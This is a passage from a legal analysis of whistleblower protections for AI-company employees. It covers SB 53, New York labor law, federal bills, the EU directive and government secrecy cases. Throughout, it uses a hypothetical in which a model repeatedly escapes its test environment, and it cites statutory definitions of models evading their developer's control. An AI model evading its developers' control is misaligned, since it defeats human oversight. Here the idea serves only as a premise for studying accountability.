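The greater threat to Newsham's rule is *Berk v. Choy*, a medical malpractice case decided in January 2026. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a federal court could not apply a Delaware law requiring patients to file an expert's statement supporting their claim, because the federal rules already specified what a complaint had to contain. The Bloomberg Law article argues that the same reasoning could prevent federal courts from applying California's requirement that a plaintiff produce evidence early in a case.

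Cobern and colleagues argued that the statute survives because *Berk* distinguished the Delaware law from an older New Jersey law that made losing shareholders pay the other side's legal fees. This argument is reasonable for the fee provision but less convincing for the motion to strike, which requires a plaintiff to show some merit before trial, much as the Delaware law did.

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Gopher Media* on June 15, 2026. On October 5 it also declined to hear *Wealthy, Inc. v. Spencer Cornelia* (2026), which concerned Nevada's anti-SLAPP statute. Neither refusal endorses Newsham's rule. According to the *Brief in Opposition* (Schnitzer, Randazza and colleagues, 2026), the losing side in the Nevada case did not question whether the statute applied in federal court until after the Ninth Circuit ruled against it. The rule still binds federal trial judges in California,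 but the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could overturn it the next time either considers it directly.

### How an AI employee could use the rule

If the San Francisco researcher's company sued her for telling the congressional office about its model, the choice of court would affect her protection. A company based in California that sues a California resident only under state law normally has to use a state court, where she would have the statute's full protection. The company could get into federal court by accusing her of stealing trade secrets under federal law, and it could add state claims for breach of contract and disloyalty. She could then use Newsham's rule against the state claims, but the Ninth Circuit does not let defendants use the statute against federal claims.

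She would probably pass the first part of the test, since telling a legislator about a dangerous product is clearly petitioning the government. The second part would be harder if she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The California Supreme Court observed in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002) that someone who breaks a valid promise not to speak has in effect given up the statute's protection. Her motion could therefore depend on whether the agreement could lawfully forbid her to talk to Congress.

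## Whistleblower laws written for AI

Under the laws described so far, the San Francisco researcher's main problem is that she cannot name a rule her company has broken. Since 2025, legislators have written whistleblower provisions for AI, partly to solve this problem. California passed the first, but she would probably lose under it too, because it covers only very large dangers and may not cover reports to Congress.

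### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It regulates *frontier developers*, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are *large frontier developers* and have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI. Employees of other companies might not know whether the law applied to their employer.

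The strongest protection is for a "covered employee," whom the California Legislature defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include harm from the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Read broadly, the definition would therefore cover anyone who works on information security, though a narrow reading would cover only part of the safety team. The law probably does not protect contractors on either reading, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

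A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
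- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. The risk that a model could help a criminal shut down hospital computers would not qualify if the criminal directed the attack. A defect that threatened hundreds of people separately over several months might not qualify either, because no single incident would be large enough. The threshold is also hard to apply in advance, because an employee could reasonably believe an escaped model was dangerous without knowing whether it would injure 20 people or 200.

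Employees outside the covered group can still use section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, to report violations of SB 53. SB 53 created new duties for companies, so these employees have more violations they can report. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If a company promised in its framework to test models only on isolated computers, an engineer who found it using connected ones could report that as a violation of SB 53.

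Under SB 53, covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a "federal authority," a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The law does not expressly protect reports to journalists. It also doesn't define "federal authority," and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the phrase may leave out members of Congress. Reporting to the attorney general is safer but might achieve little, since that office has no clear mandate to act on a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

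SB 53 lets an employee who suffers retaliation sue under the contributing-factor test, and the court can award legal fees. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from using their rights. The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so a company has more to fear from the employee's lawsuit than from the fine.

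Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, unless a report accuses them. But if only a small safety team could use the channel, a company could probably work out who had written a report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it from trying. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she has a retaliation claim only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. If she reported in good faith but without reasonable cause, and the company learned her name, it might be free to dismiss her.

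There is little evidence yet about how well these laws work. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish annual, anonymized information about reports from covered employees.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An expert panel convened by Newsom also recommended covering contractors and third parties. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, restricted the main protection to employees in safety roles and narrowed what they could report.

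It is unclear who asked for these changes. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and a Senate committee did not release any direct communications with his office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about publicity and trade secrets. A California Assembly analysis from that month lists two trade groups as opponents and three more that wanted amendments, while Anthropic supported the bill. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation, but these records do not connect any particular company to the whistleblower amendments.

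SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk before anything happens, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe the risk exists. The *Public Press* therefore overstates one result of the amendments when it reports that the law mostly protects employees only after somebody has been hurt. Most of the law's "critical safety incidents" do require harm, but the statute uses that term to define which employees it covers and what companies must report.

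Luskin (2025) criticized the final version in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomed its protection for internal reports and its requirement that companies tell employees about their rights.

### New York's RAISE Act and its general labor law

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates developers of frontier models. Its requirements take effect in January 2027. The act has no whistleblower protection, so New York relies on section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers every industry.

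Section 740 protects current and former employees, and individual contractors, if they reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A danger to one person can be enough. They may tell a supervisor or a public body, including Congress, its members and their staff. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent and serious danger. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue to get her job back and recover lost pay, and can ask for a jury.

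An AI researcher in New York therefore has better protection under a general employment law than one in California has under a law written for AI companies. The Illinois legislature followed California's approach when it passed SB 315, which requires a similar anonymous internal channel. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026.

### Senator Grassley's bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be the first federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with five senators from both parties. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), written for employers, names Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the main sponsor of the House version.

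The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at almost any business, whether or not it develops frontier models. They could report violations of federal law related to AI and security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could also report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and the danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths.

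Sayidali and colleagues consider the danger standard the bill's defining feature and describe it as protection for disclosing a danger. The U.S. Senate text is slightly narrower, because the employee has to report a *failure to respond* to a danger. If an engineer discovered a danger in the morning and called a senator that afternoon, her company could say it had not had time to respond. She would be safer if she told her manager first and gave him time to respond.

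Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who was wrong about a danger would still be protected if her belief was reasonable. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says that employees need only act in good faith, but the bill requires more, since an honest belief can still be unreasonable.

The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, and any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It does not mention the press.

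An employee who suffered retaliation would file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay with interest, plus damages that include her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

The bill's deadlines could easily confuse people. The bill takes its complaint procedure from the aviation industry's whistleblower law, which gives employees 90 days to file. It separately allows several years for a lawsuit, but an employee has to complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. Someone who noticed only the longer period could lose her case by filing too late, as Vera English did.

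The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and it doesn't appear to have gone further. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office later publicized a letter of support from 22 groups, who argued that AI insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal."

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and her co-authors thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, although Grassley's original bill already covered independent contractors. The amendment was still a proposal in August, and it is unclear whether the final defense bill will include it.

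### The Great American AI Act

Also in June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft. Its whistleblower section copies most of Grassley's bill. It protects the same workers, covers reports to the same recipients and provides the same remedies. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026) notes that the section would apply to any employer, even though most of the draft's safety rules are for frontier developers.

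The important change is in what employees could report. The draft defines an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law, and leaves out Grassley's language about danger and stolen technology. But it protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the provisions for civil servants, which cover reports of substantial and specific dangers. A researcher could argue that this gives her the same protection as a civil servant. Her company could reply that those provisions concern only federal employees. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only violations of federal AI law, which supports the company's reading.

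The draft would partly compensate for this by giving employees more federal rules to cite. Frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a federal center within 15 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the draft, unlike the state laws, does not require an incident to have caused actual harm. If a company lost control of a model and told nobody, an employee might be able to report the company's failure to disclose the incident, even if the model had hurt no one.

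Californians could lose SB 53's whistleblower protections in exchange. For three years, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the draft would "federalize," but says general labor protections would remain. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should therefore survive. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in the state's Labor Code but apply only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that the draft would block them along with the rest of SB 53. If the company was right, safety employees would lose their anonymous channel and their clearest protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

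Many observers did not expect the draft to pass the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a smaller bill based on part of the draft, and the House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) mentions audits, risk frameworks and incident reports, but not whistleblowers. None of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As of December 2026, the whistleblower section apparently remains a draft.

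### The European Union

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has also applied to reports about violations of the EU's AI Act. The directive sets out the protection that member countries' national laws must provide.

The directive protects people who learn of a violation through their work, including employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 has no such protection for relatives, which the Institute for Law & AI considers a real weakness in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI. Under the directive, the person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The report must concern a violation, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, so a danger alone is not enough.

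Employees can report inside the company or to the authorities. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. None of the American laws and bills above expressly gives AI employees the option of going public in these cases. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for some other good reason. Compensation depends on national law.

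The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and receive replies through a secure inbox. For the tool's first eight months, the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet cover the AI Act as such, so anonymity was often a user's main protection.

An employee in Paris who reported an escaped model could still have difficulty getting whistleblower protection. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Her employer might argue that an escape during testing could not violate the Act, and she could answer that she had reasonable grounds to think it did.

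### The researcher's chances under each law

The researcher in the worked example told a congressional office about a model's escapes without naming a law the company had broken.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Would it protect her? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Probably not | Congress may not be a "federal authority," and the danger must be catastrophic |
| New York's section 740 | In force | Probably, if she worked in New York | She should normally have tried to tell her employer first |
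| Grassley's bill | Apparently still in committee | Probably | She must describe a specific danger the company failed to address |
| Defense bill amendment | Unclear | Probably | Much the same as Grassley's bill |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Uncertain | She needs a violation of federal law, such as an unreported incident |
| EU directive | In force | No | She works in the United States and reported to Congress |

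The number of escapes would help her under Grassley's bill, because a company whose model keeps escaping has arguably failed to respond to the problem, but her warning would still need to be more specific.

Under SB 53, she could have improved her position by telling the attorney general or her manager. An escape fits the law's description of a model evading its developer's control, but she would also have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to expect catastrophic harm. If a large developer had promised in its published framework to stop testing after an escape but continued, she could instead report that violation, regardless of the likely harm.

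### What is new in these laws

Laws for aviation, railroads and car manufacturing protected reports about lawful but unsafe practices before SB 53 did. The *Public Press* pointed this out in correcting Wiener, who had said SB 53 was the first such law he knew of. Grassley's danger standard comes from the 1978 law for civil servants, and nuclear workers have been taking complaints to the Labor Department since the same year. The False Claims Act already protects contractors and provides double back pay. SB 53's anonymous channel also has a precedent, as public companies have had to accept anonymous complaints about their accounting since 2002.

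Other features address problems more specific to AI companies. Grassley's bill protects reports of weak security around advanced models, because a thief who copied one could use it without the developer's safeguards. SB 53 uses computing power to identify developers whose models might be dangerous, and requires them to write safety rules that employees can hold them to. Its catastrophic-risk threshold is also new, but mainly makes its protection narrower than that of most older laws.

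### The case for narrower laws

Employers worry that a broad danger standard would leave them unsure whom they could fire. The California Supreme Court took a similar concern seriously in *Gantt*. The problem could be worse in AI because experts disagree about which models are dangerous. If a researcher can reasonably believe that any more capable model threatens the public, almost every argument about a release could become a protected disclosure. Grassley's bill would also require a court to decide whether the company had responded "appropriately."

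This is a reasonable concern, but the word "specific" excludes general pessimism about AI, and New York employers already work under such a standard. These laws also don't let an employee stop a release. The company can reject her warning and go ahead, as long as it doesn't punish her for giving it.

AI companies' other main objection is about secrets and publicity. Gandhi said he took it seriously, and feared that if too many people had protection, more of them "might take advantage of this in an unfair way." The companies also wanted to avoid being "dragged in public or in private" by whistleblowers. A report about a model's weaknesses could help a competitor or a hacker. SB 53 reduces this risk by limiting who may receive reports and exempting the reports from the state's public records law. Grassley's bill would give less assurance, because an employee could go to any member of Congress,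 who might publish the information. Covering fewer employees is a crude way to protect secrets, since people on the safety team are likely to know some of the most sensitive ones.

The last objection is that these laws could burden small companies. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies in general, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said smaller firms should be building new technologies instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape." He was talking about audits and transparency reports, which cost money even when nothing goes wrong. A ban on retaliation costs much less to follow, but a company with ten employees could struggle to pay for a lawyer even against a weak claim. SB 53 reduces the burden on small companies by requiring only large developers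 to provide an anonymous channel. Grassley's bill has no exception for small companies, so a startup would face the same double back pay as Google.

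## State secrets and company confidentiality

AI companies have some reason to worry about secrecy. An employee may have the right to report a danger but have promised in writing never to reveal the facts that prove it. Fellwock and Newsham owed secrecy to the government, and breaking it could be a crime, whereas an AI researcher usually owes it to a company, which can sue her but not prosecute her.

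### The crime of revealing intercepts

In 1951 Congress made it a specific crime to disclose communications intelligence. Section 798 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code applies to anyone who knowingly and willfully publishes classified information about codes, interception equipment or any government's interception activities, or gives it to an unauthorized person. It also covers the contents of foreign governments' intercepted messages. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, and since 1994 anyone convicted must also forfeit any money made from the offense.

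This law applies to journalists as well as insiders. Prosecutors do not have to prove that publication harmed anyone, and the law has no exception for leaks that expose wrongdoing. Much of what Fellwock told *Ramparts* concerned interception, but the government never prosecuted him. The law probably also covered the ECHELON plans that Newsham gave Campbell, if they were still classified.

The one exception is for information given to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand." Newsham was therefore better protected legally when answering the House intelligence committee's questions than she would have been if she had volunteered the same secrets to a single member.

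### Agreements that last for life

People who receive a security clearance also sign a nondisclosure contract with the government, now called Standard Form 312. According to the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* from ISOO, the office that oversees classification, the duty of secrecy continues after the job ends and lasts until the government declassifies the information or releases the signer in writing. A leak doesn't end the duty, so if a newspaper prints a secret, the signer still may not confirm that the story is accurate. The signer also agrees to give the government any earnings from an unauthorized disclosure.

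Contractor employees sign the same form, but the government enforces it differently because it cannot fire them. It can revoke a Lockheed programmer's clearance, stop Lockheed from using her on secret projects and perhaps cancel the contract, which gives Lockheed its own reason to keep her quiet.

Unlike Standard Form 312, the CIA's agreement required employees to submit their writing for review before publication. The CIA's agreement led to the two leading court rulings on secrecy agreements.

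### Marchetti's book and the 30-day limit

In April 1972, three months before newspapers reported Fellwock's interview, the government sued Victor Marchetti, a former assistant to the CIA's deputy director. Marchetti had published a novel and a critical magazine article and was planning a book. A trial judge ordered him to submit anything he wrote about intelligence, even fiction, before showing it to a publisher.

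A federal appeals court upheld most of the order. Chief Judge Haynsworth, in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Victor L. Marchetti, Appellant* (1972), reasoned that Marchetti could have refused to sign, though he would not have got the job. Haynsworth also cited an older Supreme Court case in which a private manufacturer could not show the government's torpedo design to other customers. The principle was therefore never limited to government employees.

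But the ruling set limits. The agreement could cover only classified information that was not already public, and Marchetti could otherwise criticize the CIA like any other citizen. The agency had to answer within 30 days. He could challenge its decision in court, but the judge would consider only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public. Haynsworth thought judges could not tell whether a secret was important, since a fact that seemed trivial might mean a great deal to someone who knew the context. The CIA's director later made much the same argument for withholding 24 documents in Newsham's suit.

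Judge Craven disagreed on this point and would have let a former employee try to prove that a classification was arbitrary. Courts have since moved some way toward his view. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), another appeals court held that judges should check whether the CIA had properly classified the material, while deferring to the agency's expertise.

The government first demanded 339 deletions from Marchetti's book but reduced them to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to Middle Tennessee State University. About half of the deletions it first demanded were evidently not needed to protect secrets. The publisher left blank spaces where the deleted passages had been.

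### Why Snepp lost his earnings

Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. The government agreed, for the purposes of its lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless awarded the government all his profits. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

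The Court based this result on Snepp's failure to submit the book for approval. He had promised in 1968 not to publish anything about the CIA without its approval, and the trial judge found that he had misled officials into thinking he would comply. The majority said he had held a position of trust and the agency was entitled to decide for itself whether the manuscript was harmless. The CIA's director had testified that foreign sources were becoming nervous about working with an agency whose former officers published freely.

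The majority chose to take the profits because it thought other penalties would not work. Nobody could put a dollar figure on the damage to the CIA's reputation, and a small symbolic award would deter no one. A jury might award punitive damages, but proving the case at trial could force the agency to reveal more secrets. Taking the profits required no such proof, and the Court called the remedy "swift and sure."

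Justice Stevens, one of three dissenters, pointed out that the CIA would have had to approve the book as written, so Snepp had earned nothing by skipping the review. He compared Snepp's promise to a private employer's ban on working for competitors, which courts enforce only if it is reasonably necessary and does not outweigh the public interest. The majority replied that the law governing such private agreements was irrelevant to an agreement meant to protect intelligence sources.

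That reply limits how far an AI company can rely on the case. If a company claimed a former researcher's book earnings because she had not asked permission to publish, it would lack the CIA's legal duty to protect intelligence. Its claim would be much stronger if she had used its confidential information, since even the dissenters accepted that an employer can recover profits from such use.

### The dispute over "classifiable" information

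In 1983 President Reagan ordered everyone with access to classified information to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The resulting Standard Form 189 covered information that was classified or "classifiable," as did a 1981 form for especially sensitive intelligence. By early 1988 more than 1.7 million federal employees had signed Form 189, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Disclosure Form Ban Broken, Suit Charges*.

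The word "classifiable" worried employees because it seemed to cover information that nobody had classified yet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Appellees* recounts that a union sued in August 1987, arguing that an agency could classify a document after an employee had disclosed it. On December 21 the government published a narrower definition, limited to unmarked classified information and information already under review. The next day Congress passed a spending law that prohibited agencies from using forms that contained the word or that obstructed employees' communications with Congress.

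Several agencies still made about 43,000 employees sign the old form. The State Department employees' association and several members of Congress sued, but a trial judge ruled that the spending restriction interfered with the President's power over national security. The Justice Department defended the ruling, arguing that Congress could not give junior officials the right to hand secrets to any member they chose.

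In *American Foreign Service Assn. v. Garfinkel* (1989), the Supreme Court vacated the trial judge's ruling without deciding the constitutional question. The government had by then removed the disputed word and introduced Standard Form 312, which made much of the case moot.

Congress kept renewing the restriction, known as the Grassley amendment after the senator who later wrote the AI whistleblower bill. A 2012 law made a version of it permanent. Every federal nondisclosure agreement must now state that it does not alter employees' existing rights to communicate with Congress or report wrongdoing to an inspector general. The statement also applies to agreements that predate the law, according to the National Endowment for the Arts' *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*.

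This clause preserves both the rights that other laws create and the duty to protect classified information. An employee can still take a secret to an inspector general with the right clearance, but not to just any congressional aide.

Agencies have often left out the required statement. *OSC’s Enforcement of the Anti-Gag Order Provision in Whistleblower Law* (2017) reports that the U.S. Office of Special Counsel had obtained 33 corrections by January 2017. One involved a Homeland Security supervisor who told his staff not to speak to auditors because "we need to have one voice." Another followed an engineer's complaint about dangerous work by a contractor at the Hanford nuclear site, where employees had signed agreements that lacked the statement. The engineer and others also brought a fraud suit, which the contractors settled for $125 million.

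The NSA's nondisclosure agreements also did not comply with whistleblower law, according to a finding Wagner reported in *Watchdog* in August 2026.

The Trump administration has also revived the old argument about scope by proposing a nondisclosure agreement for all federal workers, including those who handle no classified information. The National Whistleblower Center (2026) objected that the agreement's category of "Confidential Government Information" was a catch-all that would discourage lawful reports. Two House Democrats introduced a bill in November to block funding for the plan (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*).

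### What a company can keep secret

A company relies on contracts and trade-secret law to protect its information because it has no power to classify it. A non-disclosure agreement may cover nearly everything an employee learns at work, for as long as the agreement specifies. If she breaks it, the company can dismiss her, sue for damages or ask a judge to order her to stop disclosing information.

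Courts sometimes refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), an oil producer hired a firm to survey a well and keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well ran under a neighbor's land, and the firm told the neighbor. An appeals court rejected the producer's suit because enforcing the promise would have helped conceal the taking of someone else's oil. An AI researcher who revealed a crime could cite the case, but it would help her less if what she revealed was dangerous but legal.

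Trade-secret law covers information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's weights would almost certainly qualify. The bare fact that a model had escaped from its test environment might not, since a competitor would gain little from knowing it. Stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime, but prosecutors must show that the accused intended an economic benefit for someone other than the owner. A researcher who warns a senator usually has no such aim.

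The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity under federal and state trade-secret laws when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they do not notify an employee, they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a trade-secret suit.

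The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee took documents from the office and gave them to his lawyer. The judge let the company's suit continue because it was not yet clear what the employee had taken or whether he had any other use for it.

The immunity would also be of limited use to the San Francisco researcher who told a congressional office about her company's model. A member of Congress probably counts as a government official for this purpose, but she did not suspect a violation of law. The immunity also does not stop the company from dismissing her. California's section 1102.5 may not prevent that either, because it lets employers act against employees who reveal trade secrets.

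### Rules against gag clauses

Some federal rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to block particular reports. Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, has forbidden anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

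The SEC can penalize a company over a confidentiality agreement without finding anyone whom the agreement silenced. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the warning had silenced. In 2023 the SEC penalized Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, so privately held AI companies cannot assume they are exempt from the rule.

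Under a December 2014 spending law, federal agencies also may not use their funds for contracts with companies whose confidentiality agreements stop employees from reporting fraud, waste or abuse to federal investigators. This would have covered Newsham's complaint about idle workers, but the law does not mention danger. The Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *General Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2016), a narrower clause for Justice Department contracts, preserves the right to report a "substantial and specific danger" to an inspector general.

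California's SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting the dangers the law describes. According to his office, Senator Chuck Grassley said his bill is not about "ending companies' rights to confidentiality."

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint about OpenAI

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an exit agreement. The signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali et al.).

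The signers asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to support open discussion, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization. Their most controversial request was that companies not punish employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other methods had failed. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. The letter therefore asked for less than a general right to publish, though it let employees judge when other methods had failed.

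The next month the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements required employees to get the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up government rewards for successful tips. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

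If the agreements did contain those terms, they would have been hard to reconcile with the SEC's rule. The SEC does not appear to have announced a penalty. Even a successful complaint would have solved only part of the signers' problem, because the rule protects reports of securities violations and the signers were mainly worried about dangers that broke no law.

### The DeepMind request

In November 2026 the *Post* reported that researchers at Google DeepMind, whose main laboratory is in London, had asked managers to remove a clause against criticizing the company. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, many had signed the clause as a condition of employment. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

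The clause still applies after an employee leaves. Google told the *Post* that it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff and had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." The company has begun omitting it from new contracts but has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

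Google's assurance has some value, but it doesn't release former employees from the clause. They would be relying on the company not to change its mind, much as Fellwock relied on the government's reluctance to try him. One employee told the *Post* that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people." Not everyone has kept quiet, though. Two DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned and warned publicly about AI's risks in September, as Kanchwala reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, but it is unclear whether either had signed the clause.

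British law may already override the clause in some cases. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include reporting a danger to someone's health or safety. The conditions for telling the public are stricter than those for telling an employer or regulator. A researcher with evidence of a specific danger might meet the stricter conditions, but one who only thought Google was moving too fast probably would not.

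Although The A.V. Club calls the clause a non-disclosure agreement, removing it would not let researchers reveal company secrets, because any separate promise of confidentiality would still bind them.

### How the two kinds of secrecy compare

| | Government secrets | Company secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Statutes, executive orders and an agreement with the government | An agreement with the employer, and trade-secret law |
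| Scope | Information that the government has classified or is deciding whether to classify | Whatever the agreement covers, and valuable information the company keeps secret |
| Duration | Until the government declassifies the information or releases the signer | The agreement's term, or as long as a trade secret stays secret |
| Penalty | Prison, loss of clearance, loss of earnings | Usually dismissal, a court order or damages, with prison possible for theft |
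| Main exceptions | Reports to authorized recipients, such as inspectors general | Reports to certain officials, mostly about lawbreaking |

Government secrecy rules are much harsher than company confidentiality rules, but their exceptions are better suited to warnings about danger. A federal employee can report a serious danger to an inspector general even if it breaks no law and the details are secret. Most federal exceptions that allow people to disclose company secrets require a suspected violation, so a researcher with a similar warning may have no clear right to reveal the details to anyone outside the company.

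### An AI employee doing classified work

The distinction is hardest to apply when one person has a duty to protect both state secrets and company information. The Pentagon has confirmed agreements with seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, to use their AI on classified networks, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's deal. They could object publicly without knowing how the military used the models.

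Suppose an engineer who works on those networks finds that a model invents details when it summarizes military intelligence. Her company could release her from its confidentiality agreement, but it could not authorize her to reveal classified information. She would have to report the problem to someone authorized to receive that information, such as an inspector general. If the model was summarizing intercepted messages, telling a reporter might also violate section 798.

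The same fault might appear in the company's public chatbot. She could probably describe what she had seen there, as long as she did not reveal that the military had the same problem. But Standard Form 312 requires her to check with an official if she is unsure whether something is classified, so she might have to alert the government before she could warn the public.

### A warning that would spread the danger

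Some secrets deserve protection no matter who owns them. If a researcher published a model's weights to prove the model could help make a biological weapon, anyone could copy it and remove its safeguards. Publishing a working method for getting past those safeguards would pose a similar problem.

In most cases she could give a useful warning without either. She could tell the public that the model had provided dangerous instructions and that managers had released it anyway, then give the details privately to an official who could test the claim. *CounterSpy* could likewise have criticized the CIA's use of diplomatic cover without printing 225 names. The difficulty is finding an official with enough technical knowledge and a secure place to keep the evidence. A congressional intelligence committee has staff with security clearances for this purpose, but a state attorney general may have nobody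 who can evaluate an AI model.

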